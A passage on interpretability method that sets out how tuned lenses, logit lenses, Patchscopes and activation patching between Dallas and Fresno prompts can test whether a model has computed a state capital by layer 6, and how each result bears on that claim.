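A fully trained tuned lens should then find the answer at layer 6 or earlier. If it finds the answer only at layer 10, the early reading is suspect, because training could have kept the logit lens's answer at layer 6 if that had helped predict the output. If it finds the answer at layer 3, the claim may still hold, but layer 6 is no longer a good estimate of when the answer forms. If both lenses first find the answer at layer 6, that supports the claim only weakly.

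Testing a second architecture matters only if the study makes claims about models in general. If the logit lens doesn't show the answer until layer 20 in a 24-layer model from another family, this counts against the claim that models have usually computed the answer halfway through, but not against the claim about the original model.

The first edits change the directions that most influence the lens at layer 6. If they move the lens towards "Sacramento" but the model's output towards "Houston", the lens is a poor guide to what the model does with that state. A Patchscopes reading of "Texas" would also count against the claim. So would a reading of "Austin" if an average state also produced it.

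A more direct test is to copy the whole layer 6 state at the last position from the Dallas run into the Fresno run. If the claim is right, the output will change to "Austin". If it stays "Sacramento", and changes only when the copy comes from layer 9 or later, the later layers were still drawing necessary information from earlier positions, which is strong evidence against the claim. If the output changes at layer 6, the state contains enough to determine the answer, but perhaps only as "capital" and "Texas".

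One can separate these possibilities by replacing only the "Texas" part of the layer 6 state in the Dallas run with "California". If the output changes to "Sacramento", the model was still using the US state to work out the capital, which counts against the claim. If that edit has no effect but replacing "Austin" with "Sacramento" changes the output, the claim has good support for this question. If neither edit changes the output, the result is inconclusive, because later layers may use the same information along other directions.
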